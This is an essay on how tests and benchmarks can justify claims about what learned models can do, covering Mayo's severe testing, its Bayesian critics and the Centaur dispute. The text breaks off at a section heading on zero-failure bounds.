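# Severe tests and what they warrant about the capabilities of learned models

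## What a capability claim says and why failures cannot be listed

A capability claim states what a learned model can or cannot do, or how reliably it does it. Examples are "This model can add ten-digit numbers" and "This model cannot help a beginner write working malware". Companies make such claims when they release a model, and regulators and customers act on them. The evidence usually comes from tests, which cover a tiny part of the situations the claim applies to. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers disagree about how so few tests could justify a claim about the rest.

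A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. The main example is the large language model, which works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. Its core is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Other software cuts text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and repeats. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the core function and count everything around it, including the wording of the prompt, among the "background conditions" of a test. They admit this is largely a convention, but a capability claim needs some such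 choice. For example, a company may wrap a model in a filter that blocks harmful answers. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares this to putting a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, and a claim about the glass differs from a claim about the glass and box together.

An evaluation is any procedure that takes a model and produces a judgement of it. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) define the term about that broadly, but show that practice was narrow. Nearly all of the 200 papers they sampled from leading language and vision conferences evaluated a model, typically by reporting single figures without error bars, and often on test data from the same distribution as the training data. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro,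 Mester and colleagues (2025) collect the usual vocabulary for capability evaluations: a task (a mapping from inputs to outputs), a subject, the inputs it receives, and a metric that turns its outputs into a number.

A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that others can repeat, usually a set of questions with an answer key and a metric. The MATH benchmark, for instance, contains 12,500 competition problems. Suppose a model solves 62.5% of them. Voudouris and colleagues argue that even if the problems were a fair sample, this figure would only estimate the share of similar problems the model gets right, and would not show how well it handles problems with different properties. Harding and Sharadin add that a benchmark cannot be part of the definition of a capability. There is always some gap between what a benchmark tests and what matters in use, and most capabilities that people care about have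 no benchmark.

### Four kinds of claim

The word "can" is used for several claims that need different evidence. An existence claim is that a model can do a task at least sometimes under stated conditions. A rate claim is that it succeeds, or fails, at a stated rate on inputs from a stated distribution. A robustness claim is that it succeeds on every input, or every variation of a task, in a stated class. An inability claim is that it cannot do a task however anyone prompts it, equips it or trains it further within a stated budget. The table has an example of each for adding two ten-digit numbers.

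| Claim | Stated for ten-digit addition | One success | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model sometimes gives the right sum when a user asks in plain English | Proves the claim | Proves almost nothing |
| Rate | The model is right on 99% of pairs, with every pair equally likely | Weak evidence: a model that is right half the time also succeeds half the time | Weak evidence: a 99% model fails once in a hundred tries |
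| Robustness | The model is right on every pair, in every ordinary wording | Proves that one case worked | Refutes the claim |
| Inability | The model cannot find the sum with any prompt, tool or further training that $1,000 will buy | Refutes the claim | Proves almost nothing |

The inability claim in the table is false of almost any model that can use a calculator. If the claim excludes calculators, it becomes a different claim that may be true, so the statement has to include the budget.

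The entries for a single success need a qualification about luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer, so on a literal reading the existence claim is true of it for every task that ends in a written answer. A success is therefore weaker evidence of capability the more easily chance could have produced it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sum that takes four tokens to write, UNIFORM would produce the right answer about once in 6 × 10^18 attempts, whereas a random guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success and sets two thresholds, a very low one below which a correct answer is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably.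 Tasks that the model solves only by lucky guesses fall below the higher threshold. Which threshold matters depends on the use. A bookkeeper needs reliable addition, but for something like hate speech even a single success may be unacceptable.

Failures can mislead as well. A model may fail an item because its output was unstable, the wording was ambiguous, or the scoring software misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation and does not diagnose the cause from it. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who misunderstands the question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs.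 Similarly, a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. So even though one counterexample can refute a robustness claim, someone has to check the counterexample first.

### Why nobody can try every case

A robustness claim would be easy to establish if an evaluator could run through the whole class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

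50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

A billion machines, each trying a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tried fewer than 10^36 prompts by now. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves far too many to try. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts of 100 tokens, and many models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

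Narrowing the task helps only if few enough inputs remain to test them all. There are 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and testing each pair in just one wording would take about 2.6 billion years at a thousand sums a second. Two-digit addition has only 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the general point that trying every input proves correctness when the set of inputs is finite and small enough. For a language model, the proof would cover only those 8,100 sums in the wording used, with random token sampling switched off. It would not cover "twenty-three plus thirty-four", or the same sum inside a question about apples.

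The problem is older than learned models. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

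People often quote the remark without the argument around it, which is about black boxes. A tester who knows nothing of how a mechanism works can only sample its behavior, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's remedy, described in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), was for the programmer to study the structure of a program until it is clear that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

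A programmer who writes out the school method of addition produces a loop over the columns with one branch, which writes the last digit and carries one if the column total is above nine. The program divides all possible inputs into a few groups, based on whether a column produces a carry, whether a carry comes in, and whether there is a carry out of the last column. The specification, ordinary arithmetic, gives the right answer in each. Every column goes through the same loop, and this reasoning connects the tested sums to the untried ones, so a dozen well-chosen sums support a claim about numbers of any length the machine can hold.

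A neural network offers no comparable grouping. The code that runs it is short, and nearly every prompt passes through the same lines of multiplication and addition, so a single test can exercise almost all of the code without showing how the model behaves on other prompts. Prompts differ in the numbers that flow through the code, and billions of parameters shape those numbers. An evaluator who tried to group prompts by which internal units they switch on would face up to 2^1000 patterns, about 10^301, for one layer of 1,000 on-off units, with no labels linking patterns to kinds of sum. A model that carries correctly in the third column may have learned a different method for the eighth.

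The specification is often missing too. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, observe that unit testing in software, which tests one small piece of code at a time, depends on the tester knowing how that piece should behave. That condition holds for arithmetic but not for a task like "summarise this report well". They also complain that testers of learned models mostly average results over a test set, which can hide severe weaknesses in the 1% of cases that a model with 99% accuracy gets wrong.

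Researchers have tried to supply the groups by hand. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports an experiment on 100 versions of a language model that classified product reviews. The versions had similar accuracy on familiar data, but their scores on test suites for eight narrower skills were a strong signal of how well each version did on unfamiliar kinds of data. Hand-made groups evidently carry information that the overall average loses. Still, a correlation across 100 models is much weaker than a programmer's reason for thinking that one case represents all the others in its group.

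### What it is for a model to "try"

Correct answers can also come from something other than the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding. They build their account of capability to exclude such cases, adapting an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. In their version, a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which the following holds reliably across questions: if the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, then it succeeds.

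"Trying" is their shorthand for the if-clause, and it implies no will or intention. They propose a two-part behavioural test for it. Changes to the input that matter to the task should change the output, and changes that don't matter should not. For example, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave it at 57. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but it fails the second part because rewording the question produces a new random number. A model that always answers one below the true sum passes both parts, so it counts as trying to add even though its answers are wrong.

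To apply the account, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers that fail the test for trying, and checks how reliably the rest succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to attribute the capability. Harding and Sharadin grant that the verdict deserves less trust when few answers remain, and that the second part of the test cannot be applied to some tasks, such as translation, because almost any change to the input matters.

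In terms of the four claims, a capability in this sense is a high rate claim that holds under at least one set of conditions, not counting non-attempts. Denying a capability therefore means showing that the claim holds under no set of conditions. The conditions include prompts, and there are 10^470 short ones, so listing cases cannot establish a denial, just as it cannot establish a robustness claim. The inability claim is broader still because it also covers further training. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, though they accept that if very little training brings out a skill, the original probably had it. Much of elicitation, the practice of drawing out a model's best performance, consists of searching through these conditions.

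The account makes good sense of models that refuse. Developers train models on human preferences partly so that they decline harmful requests, and carefully worded prompts often get around the refusals. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, the training has mostly changed how often the model tries, without changing what happens when it does. A harder case is refusal training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever produces an attempt. Most people would then say that the model has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may remain true. Philosophers call this the Lehrer-Chisholm objection to conditional accounts of human ability, and *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) offers an explanation of why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin can reply by requiring that the attempt be available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability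 of the outputs that would count as an attempt. This seems reasonable, but it makes the capability depend on a probability that may be too small to detect in any feasible number of trials.

Voudouris and colleagues treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass, and would rather measure how the probability of success changes with the demands of the task than give a yes-or-no verdict. They write this probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. For addition, π might be the number of digits, and a curve through results at five, ten and fifteen digits would give some indication of performance at twelve without anyone listing the twelve-digit sums. This is probably the most attractive way to avoid enumeration, provided that the number of digits really is what makes sums hard for the model. They concede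 that for most tasks nobody yet knows which features make the task hard.

There are five views on what can justify a capability claim when nobody can list the failures. On the severe-testing view, the justification is severity, roughly the probability that the test would have shown the claim to be false if it were. The sampling view relies on random draws from a target distribution, the adversarial view on a determined search for failures, and the measurement view on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure. The fifth view relies on proofs and on evidence from inside the model. Proponents of these views disagree about whether anyone can measure severity, whether a failed search shows that a capability is absent, and whether a test still counts as evidence when the model has seen it, recognises it or cheats.

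## The severe-testing view and its Bayesian critics

The severe-testing view comes from the philosophy of science, above all from Karl Popper. Popper thought that agreement with the data is weak support for a theory, since a vague enough theory agrees with almost anything. He judged a theory by whether it survived repeated and serious attempts to prove it wrong. His examples of theories that were not open to such tests were Freudian psychoanalysis, which could explain a personality trait or its absence, and Marxist sociology, which could explain worker unrest or its absence. Einstein's general relativity, by contrast, predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight about twice as far as Newton's theory implied, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 solar eclipse could have contradicted that prediction.

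Popper also cared about how much a theory rules out. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, illustrate this with two weather forecasts from the psychologist Paul Meehl. The first is that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and the second is that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has 2^30 possible patterns of wet and dry days, about a billion. The first forecast is right in 4,060 of them and the second in only one. Most people would find the second forecast more impressive if it came true, because it had many more ways to go wrong.

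Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, moved the emphasis from the theory to the test. Her account, error statistics, focuses on how capable a method was of revealing a mistake, and it has a weak and a strong severity principle. Under the weak principle, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding flaws in the claim even if they existed. For example, if the right answer to every question on a quiz is "yes", a model that says yes to everything scores 100%, so a perfect score is no evidence that a model understood the questions. Mayo calls such cases BENT, short for "bad evidence, no test".

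The strong severity principle adds that a test result is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim but found few or none. Anyone who wants to rely on a model after testing it needs this principle. It goes further than Popper, who held that surviving tests reflects a theory's past performance and gives no grounds for expecting future success.

Mayo turns the principles into a requirement with two parts. For data to warrant a claim C,

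- (S-1) C must agree with the data, and
- (S-2) with high probability, C would not have passed the test so well if C were false.

The second part leads to a numerical measure, SEV(T, x, C), of how severely claim C passes test T with result x. It is the probability that, if C were false, T would have produced a result that fits C less well than x does.

### The water plant

In *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, an extract from her 2018 book, Mayo calculates severity for an accident at a water plant. (N-P stands for Neyman and Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis tests she reinterprets.) Engineers have repaired the plant's cooling system, and the water it discharges should average no more than about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 measurements at random times and get an average of 152 degrees. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average has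 a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree.

Take the claim that the true mean is above 150. It is false if the true mean is 150 or lower. If the mean were exactly 150, the inspectors' result would be two standard errors too high, and they would have got a lower average about 98% of the time:

SEV(above 150) = Pr(average < 152, if the true mean is 150) = Pr(Z < 2) ≈ 0.98,

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the true mean were 149, an average below 152 would be more probable still. The boundary value of 150 therefore gives the lowest severity, and one calculation covers every way in which the claim could be false.

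Now take the claim that the mean is above 153, which Mayo imagines would be a full emergency. The same reasoning gives

SEV(above 153) = Pr(average < 152, if the true mean is 153) = Pr(Z < −1) ≈ 0.16.

If the water were exactly 153 degrees, the average would have been above 152 about 84% of the time. The inspectors have a good indication that the water is too warm and very poor evidence of an emergency. A conventional significance test would show only that the result was high enough to reject "150 or below", and people can easily infer more from that than the data support.

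Assessing severity also helps avoid reading too much into a failure to find a problem. Suppose the average had been 151, too low to reject the hypothesis that the mean is 150 or below. The claim that the mean is at most 150 would have a severity of only 0.16, because water at 150 degrees would give an average above 151 only 16% of the time. The claim that it is at most 153 would have a severity of about 0.98. So the inspectors could rule out an emergency but couldn't say that the plant complied.

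### A benchmark score

The calculation carries over to a benchmark with little change. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are independent random draws from the target distribution, the population of questions that the claim is about. The claims of interest are rate claims, of the form "the true success rate is above p". A result fits such a claim less well than 90 does if it is lower than 90. The severity is therefore the probability of scoring 89 or less when the true rate is exactly p, which comes from the binomial distribution:

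SEV(rate above p) = Pr(X ≤ 89), where X is the number correct out of 100 at a true rate of p.

The second column of the table gives the results, and the third shows what happens if the model gets the same percentage on a test ten times as long.

| Claim about the true rate | Severity with 90 of 100 | Severity with 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 0.99 | More than 0.999 |
| Above 0.85 | 0.90 | More than 0.999 |
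| Above 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Above 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A model with a true rate of 0.80 would score 90 or more only about once in 170 tests, so a score of 90 is strong evidence that the rate is higher than 0.80. A model with a true rate of 0.90 would score 90 or more 58% of the time, so the same score can't show that the rate is above 0.90. A longer test with the same 90% score would give stronger evidence that the rate exceeds a given value below 0.90, but almost no more evidence that it exceeds 0.90, because the observed score is exactly 90%.

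These figures depend on whether a tie with the observed result counts as a worse fit. Temperatures vary continuously, so it makes no difference how an average of exactly 152 is counted. Test scores are whole numbers, so an evaluator who counted a score of exactly 90 as a worse fit would get 0.55 for "above 0.90" instead of 0.42. The table leaves ties out, which is the more cautious choice.

A severity of 0.42 is also no evidence that the claim is false. The opposite claim, that the rate is at most 0.90, has a severity of about 0.45, because a model with a rate of 0.90 would score above 90 about 45% of the time. Neither claim has passed a severe test. The score does support a range, because the claim that the rate is above 0.85 has a severity of 0.90 and the claim that it is at most 0.95 has a severity of 0.97.

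The arithmetic depends on statistical assumptions that it does not test. A commenter on Mayo's water-plant example pointed out that a smaller excess over 150 would have been enough to reject the null hypothesis under a different assumption about how single measurements vary, and wrote that "models import severity". Mayo answered that she had deliberately chosen the simplest case, and that when the underlying model is in question, an inference is provisional until someone has audited it.

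The audit can matter a great deal for a benchmark. Suppose the 100 questions are 20 questions in five wordings each, and the model gets all five wordings right or all five wrong. The score then amounts to 18 out of 20, and the severity of "above 0.80" falls from 0.99 to 0.79. Or suppose a developer runs ten separate tests of 100 fresh questions each and publishes only the best score, which is 90. A model with a true rate of 0.85 would score 90 or more on at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, so the severity of "above 0.85" drops from 0.90 to 0.35. The published score is the same in each case, but severity depends on the whole procedure that produced it, including the parts the developer didn't report.

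### Networks that seem to see as people do

The best-developed application of severity to learned models comes from psychology. Neural networks now sort photographs of objects about as accurately as people do, and many researchers have inferred that the networks do it in a similar way. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject this inference in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. They argue that severe testing matters especially for opaque models with many free parameters, because such a model may solve a task in several ways. One would expect a high score on ordinary photographs whether the network saw as people do or relied on something quite different that happens to correlate with the right label.

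Mayo (2026) took up their argument in a January blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. She describes one of their experiments, warning that she is no expert in the field. People and networks learn, without being told the rule, to sort objects by how their parts are arranged, for instance by which part is above which. Both groups do well on new objects that keep the arrangement. When the experimenters swap the parts, so that what was above is now below, people put the object in a different category, but the networks keep it in the same one. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the parts.

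The alternative to the hypothesis that the network uses relations is that it uses only parts. A parts-only network would score as well on the ordinary test objects as one that used relations, so the test's severity against this alternative is close to zero, however high the score. A million more objects of the same kind would not have raised the severity. The swapped objects separate the two possibilities almost completely.

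Bowers and colleagues report that reviewers and editors in this area often reject "negative results" and ask for "solutions", meaning models that do resemble people. Mayo thinks "negative" understates the findings. A null result in a significance test usually means only that the test found no effect, perhaps because it was weak. But the swap experiment, if it has no hidden flaw, comes close to refuting a definite claim about mechanism. She recommends calling such results "falsifying".

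Not everyone accepts the priorities behind this. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and his co-authors argued that current deep networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision. Love and Mok (2023) replied that this approach would replace networks that have some competence at recognising objects with toy models that reproduce a list of laboratory findings, and that it neglects the most basic test, whether a model can do its task at all. They have a point, because a model of vision that can't recognise a dog is missing something important. But the swap experiment tests a further claim, that a network recognises dogs the way people do. The two camps are also closer than the exchange suggests. In their response to commentators, Bowers and his co-authors agreed that deep networks would play an important part in modelling human vision.

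### The dispute over Centaur

A more recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that psychologists trained to predict what people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments that they had put into plain text. The collection includes more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They present Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

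In the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and measured how much probability it gave to the responses of the other 10%. Centaur beat the specialised psychological models in all but one comparison. Its average score corresponds to giving the actual response a probability of about 64%, against about 57% for the specialised models.

Bowers and four colleagues objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that this was not a severe test. The unseen participants had done the same experiments as those in the training data, so a model could predict them well by learning how people usually respond in each experiment, without sharing any of the mental limits that produce those responses. The critics therefore changed the experiments. In a digit-span task, where people repeat back a list of digits and usually manage about seven, Centaur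 could often recall 256 correctly. In a reaction-time task, it would report responding in one millisecond, or in any other time the instructions specified. Psych-101 included both kinds of task.

The critics had trouble publishing this. In a comment below Mayo's post, Bowers quotes the replies he received. An editor at *Nature* declined the commentary partly because the Centaur team had acknowledged that the model wasn't a theory, "nor should it be expected to replicate in extreme situations". *eLife* objected to a criticism that hinged on "one result that could change with training data/regime". Bowers answers that it isn't extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory, and that even if some later model passes, the one in *Nature* failed. The quotations come from Bowers, and the full letters might read differently. Still, the *eLife* objection seems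 weak, because any result about a trained model, favourable or not, could change with different training.

The Centaur paper had gone beyond testing the model on unseen participants. Binz and colleagues also let it run through whole experiments on its own, with its earlier responses fed back to it. They describe this as a much stronger test, which other researchers call model falsification. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, scores that were statistically equivalent within a margin of three points. In another study, it predicted human players' choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, a pattern similar to that seen in people. The team then tried Centaur on material it hadn't trained on. It still outperformed a specialised model when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar game,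 and when the slot-machine game had three machines instead of two. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than plain Llama did, although Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning.

The model could have failed some of these tests, so its success on them is some evidence in its favor. They are severe tests of the alternative that Centaur had only learned the surface wording of its training experiments. They provide little evidence about whether it has human limits, since none of them tested it on a task where a human would fail and a computer wouldn't. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested another alternative, that the model relies on statistical cues in the record of earlier responses and largely ignores the task. They removed the task information or replaced it with misleading instructions, and argued that understanding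 instructions is the model's fundamental limitation. Live Science asked the Centaur team about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

Binz has varied in how widely he says the model applies. Helmholtz Munich, his institute, quotes him as saying that the tool predicts behaviour "in any situation described in natural language". He told BBC Science Focus, in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that "eventually it breaks down" far enough outside the experiments in Psych-101, that there are no guarantees for new experiments, and that users have to check case by case.

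Much of the dispute goes away once the two claims are separated. There is good evidence for the rate claim that Centaur predicts people well in experiments like those in Psych-101, but the 256 digits refute the robustness claim that it predicts people in any experiment that can be written down. Separating the claims doesn't answer the critics' further objection that even a model with a human memory span might explain nothing about the mind. That objection is about construct validity, because it concerns what a prediction score measures.

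### The Bayesian objections

In Bayesian statistics, probabilities express degrees of belief, and evidence changes them. Many Bayesians see no place for severity because they think data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis made those data. On this view, other results the test might have produced are irrelevant. Van Dongen and colleagues are Bayesians who disagree. They think Popper was right to demand severe tests but that Mayo's function doesn't capture what he wanted.

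Their first complaint is that SEV does not depend on how specific a prediction is. The forecaster who named the third, fourth and seventh gets no more credit under S-1 and S-2 than the one who said "three days". SEV also does not depend on what is normal. They alter the water-plant example so that the water usually averages 100 degrees. The inspectors again measure 152, with a standard error of 1. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16, so under Mayo's rule the inspectors still cannot claim an emergency, although the water is 52 degrees hotter than it should be and anyone in charge would act at once.

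The example is less damaging than it looks. "Above 151" passes with a severity of 0.84 and "above 150" with 0.98, and a manager whose water normally runs at 100 degrees has good reason to act on those results. Whether to act depends on the costs of being wrong, which Mayo says a policy decision would bring in separately, through a loss function. The variant does show a real difference between the two approaches. If the only possibilities were a working system at 100 degrees and a broken one at 153, a reading of 152 would be decisive evidence for 153. SEV compares "above 153" with every lower temperature, including 152.9, which a reading of 152 can't rule out.

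This leads to their second complaint, that a test is severe only relative to an alternative. They give the example of testing the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the alternative is that all swans are black, observing one white swan is enough to decide between them. If the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, one white swan provides almost no evidence either way, and separating the two takes a large sample. If the alternative is everything else that could be true, no test is severe. They conclude that severity must be assessed by comparing named hypotheses.

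Their own proposal starts from the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the first hypothesis made the data ten times as probable as the second did. For a hypothesis that restricts a quantity to part of its possible range, compared with a broad model that allows the whole range, it takes a simple form:

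Bayes factor = (share of belief inside the restricted range after the data) / (share of belief inside it before the data).

For example, if every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally credible before the score of 90 out of 100, the vague claim "the rate is above 0.5" starts with a probability of 50% and ends at nearly 100%. Its Bayes factor is therefore about 2, and no result could have raised it above 2. The more specific claim "the rate is between 0.85 and 0.95" goes from 10% to about 90%, a Bayes factor of about 9. The specific claim was riskier and gets more credit, much as Popper wanted.

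Van Dongen and colleagues make the same point with an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. Under a vague hypothesis, one treatment has a success rate below 50% and the other above 50%. Under a specific one, the rates are 20 to 30% and 70 to 80%. With 20 patients per treatment and results of exactly 25% and 75%, the Bayes factor is 3.89 for the vague hypothesis and 16.53 for the specific one. With only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is still 4.37, higher than for the vague one with 20. However, the specific hypothesis's Bayes factor drops quickly towards zero when the results stray from the predicted range.

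Severity then enters when the experiment is designed. Before collecting any data, a researcher can work out how decisive the result is likely to be, in one direction or the other. The measure is the expected evidential value, the average size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor over all the results that might occur:

E|log BF| = Σ p(y) × |log BF(y)|,

where y runs over the possible results and p(y) is the probability of each. A value near zero means that the hypotheses predict much the same thing and the experiment is hardly worth running. In the trial with 20 patients per treatment the value is 3.14 for the vague hypothesis and 6.32 for the specific one.

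The researcher can also calculate how often the experiment would produce misleading evidence. In one example from van Dongen and colleagues, with 36 people in each of two groups and a real effect of moderate size, the data would favour "no effect" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. They don't count this as a severe test. With 190 people per group, the chance of misleading evidence is 1% or less. They therefore see no reason for a Bayesian to give up error control.

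Van Dongen and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same whether the researcher fixed the number of questions in advance or kept adding questions until the score looked good. Mayo regards that as a serious defect, because stopping at a convenient moment makes it easier for a false claim to pass. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that this should be dealt with when the test is planned. That would satisfy someone who designs the test, but it is less help to a customer who reads a developer's published score, had no part in the planning, and wants to know how easily the score could have come about even if the claim were false.

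### Well tested and probable

A reader of Mayo's water-plant example observed that her severity values equal ordinary Bayesian probabilities if every temperature is treated as equally credible at the start. On that assumption, the 0.16 severity for "above 153" is also the probability that the water is above 153. Mayo replied that agreement on the numbers does not settle the disagreement about interpretation. In her account, probability applies to the method and describes how capable a test was of exposing an error. A well-tested claim therefore need not be probable, and some claims are probable even though no one has tested them.

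Severity and Bayesian probability differ once the starting beliefs aren't even. Suppose that 99% of models of a certain type have a true success rate of 0.80 and the remaining 1% have a rate of 0.90. A tester picks one at random and it scores 90 out of 100. The claim "the rate is above 0.80" passes with a severity of 0.99, but its probability by Bayes's theorem is only about 28%, because 0.90 models are so rare that the score more likely came from a lucky 0.80 model. Someone who knows these proportions and has to decide whether to use the model should go by the 28%. For most capability claims, however, nobody knows such proportions. There is no settled population of models from which a new one is a random draw, and two experts may start from very different beliefs, though they can still agree on the severity.

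Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, think that neither side has the right tools. They cite a theorem showing that when a Bayesian has no real prior information and starts from default beliefs, there are always some false hypotheses that tend to receive high probability. Against Mayo, they argue that conventional tests can show only whether data are incompatible with a hypothesis, not whether the data support it. Their method gives each hypothesis two numbers, one for how plausible it remains and one for how much support it has. For the benchmark score of 90 out of 100, the claim "above 0.90" would be fully plausible and have no support. That is arguably a clearer report than a severity of 0.42, which readers may mistake for a 42% chance that the claim is true.

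### Alternatives that nobody has listed

The objection about "everything else" matters most for learned models. It doesn't apply to Mayo's water plant, where "above 153" can be false only if the mean temperature is 153 or lower, so a calculation at the boundary value covers every alternative. It also doesn't apply to a claim about a success rate, as long as the questions are random draws from the target distribution. A model might fail in many unsuspected ways, but each of them lowers the success rate, and the calculation doesn't require identifying them.

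Suppose the claim is instead about robustness, that a model adds every pair of ten-digit numbers correctly in one fixed wording, and the model gets 100 out of 100 randomly chosen sums right. How severely this result tests the claim depends on how the claim might be false.

| How the claim could be false | Severity of 100 correct random sums |
|---|---|
| The model errs at random on 5% of pairs | 0.99 |
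| The model errs only when all ten columns produce a carry | 0.22 |
| The model errs on a single pair | About 10^−18 |

About one random pair in 400 produces a carry in every column, so 100 random sums will probably contain none. A tester who suspects that a model fails on such sums can include some on purpose (5,555,555,555 plus itself is one), and a model with that weakness would fail them. Otherwise, the tester will probably see a perfect score and not learn of the weakness. One could also imagine a model that is right on exactly the 100 tested pairs and wrong on all the others. The test has zero severity against that alternative, and any test that doesn't try every pair has zero severity against a model that is right only on the pairs it tries.

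Mayo answers this kind of worry by probing errors piecemeal. In her replies to readers of the water-plant example, she asks whether the method would have found a flaw if the claim were false "or a given flaw present", and she insists that a problem has to be specified before anyone can appraise solutions to it. On this reading, "C is false" stands for one definite mistake at a time. A tester rules out random slips, then long carries, then reliance on parts instead of relations, and reports each result separately, without having to assign a probability to all the other ways C could be false. Careful experimenters usually work this way, and it makes the 0.99 in the table a sound finding about random slips. Testing this way also concedes most of what van Dongen and colleagues asked for, since each finding concerns a specified rival to C.

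The problem is no easier for Bayesians. To say how strongly 100 correct sums support the claim over its denial, they need the probability of that result if the claim is false, which is an average over the ways it could be false, weighted by how credible each one is. If all the weight goes to random slips at 5%, the Bayes factor for the claim is about 170. If the three possibilities in the table get equal weight, it falls to about 1.7. A possibility nobody has thought of gets no weight, so the Bayes factor can come out far too high. A cautious Bayesian might hold back some belief for "something else", but that hypothesis is too vague to give a probability for 100 correct sums. Comparing only named rivals avoids the difficulty, but it can show only that one hypothesis is better supported than the others on the list, and all of them may be wrong.

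A claim about every case therefore needs a list of alternatives, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good the list is. Dijkstra's programmer could get the list from the structure of the program. For a neural network, it has mostly come from earlier surprises, like the swapped parts and the 256 digits, and each surprise can weaken the evidence from tests that were already complete. The networks' scores on ordinary objects didn't change when somebody thought of swapping the parts, but they stopped being evidence that the networks used relations. An evaluator who reports severity for a robustness claim should name the alternatives it was calculated against. If a named alternative has no simple formula, the probability of catching it has to be measured, for instance by planting the failure in a model and seeing whether the test detects it.

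## The sampling view and bounds on failure rates

The sampling view does not require a list of the ways a model might fail, because it only makes a claim about how often the model fails. If a tester draws inputs at random from the target distribution, any weakness in the model will tend to appear about as often in the test as in use.

The number of possible inputs doesn't matter either. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of five million, because its error depends on how many people the pollster asks. Likewise, a few hundred random sums support the same claim about a model's error rate on ten-digit addition as on two-digit addition, although there are 10^16 times as many ten-digit sums. This is the best argument for the sampling view, since the size of the input space made testing look hopeless.

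### The zero-failure bound

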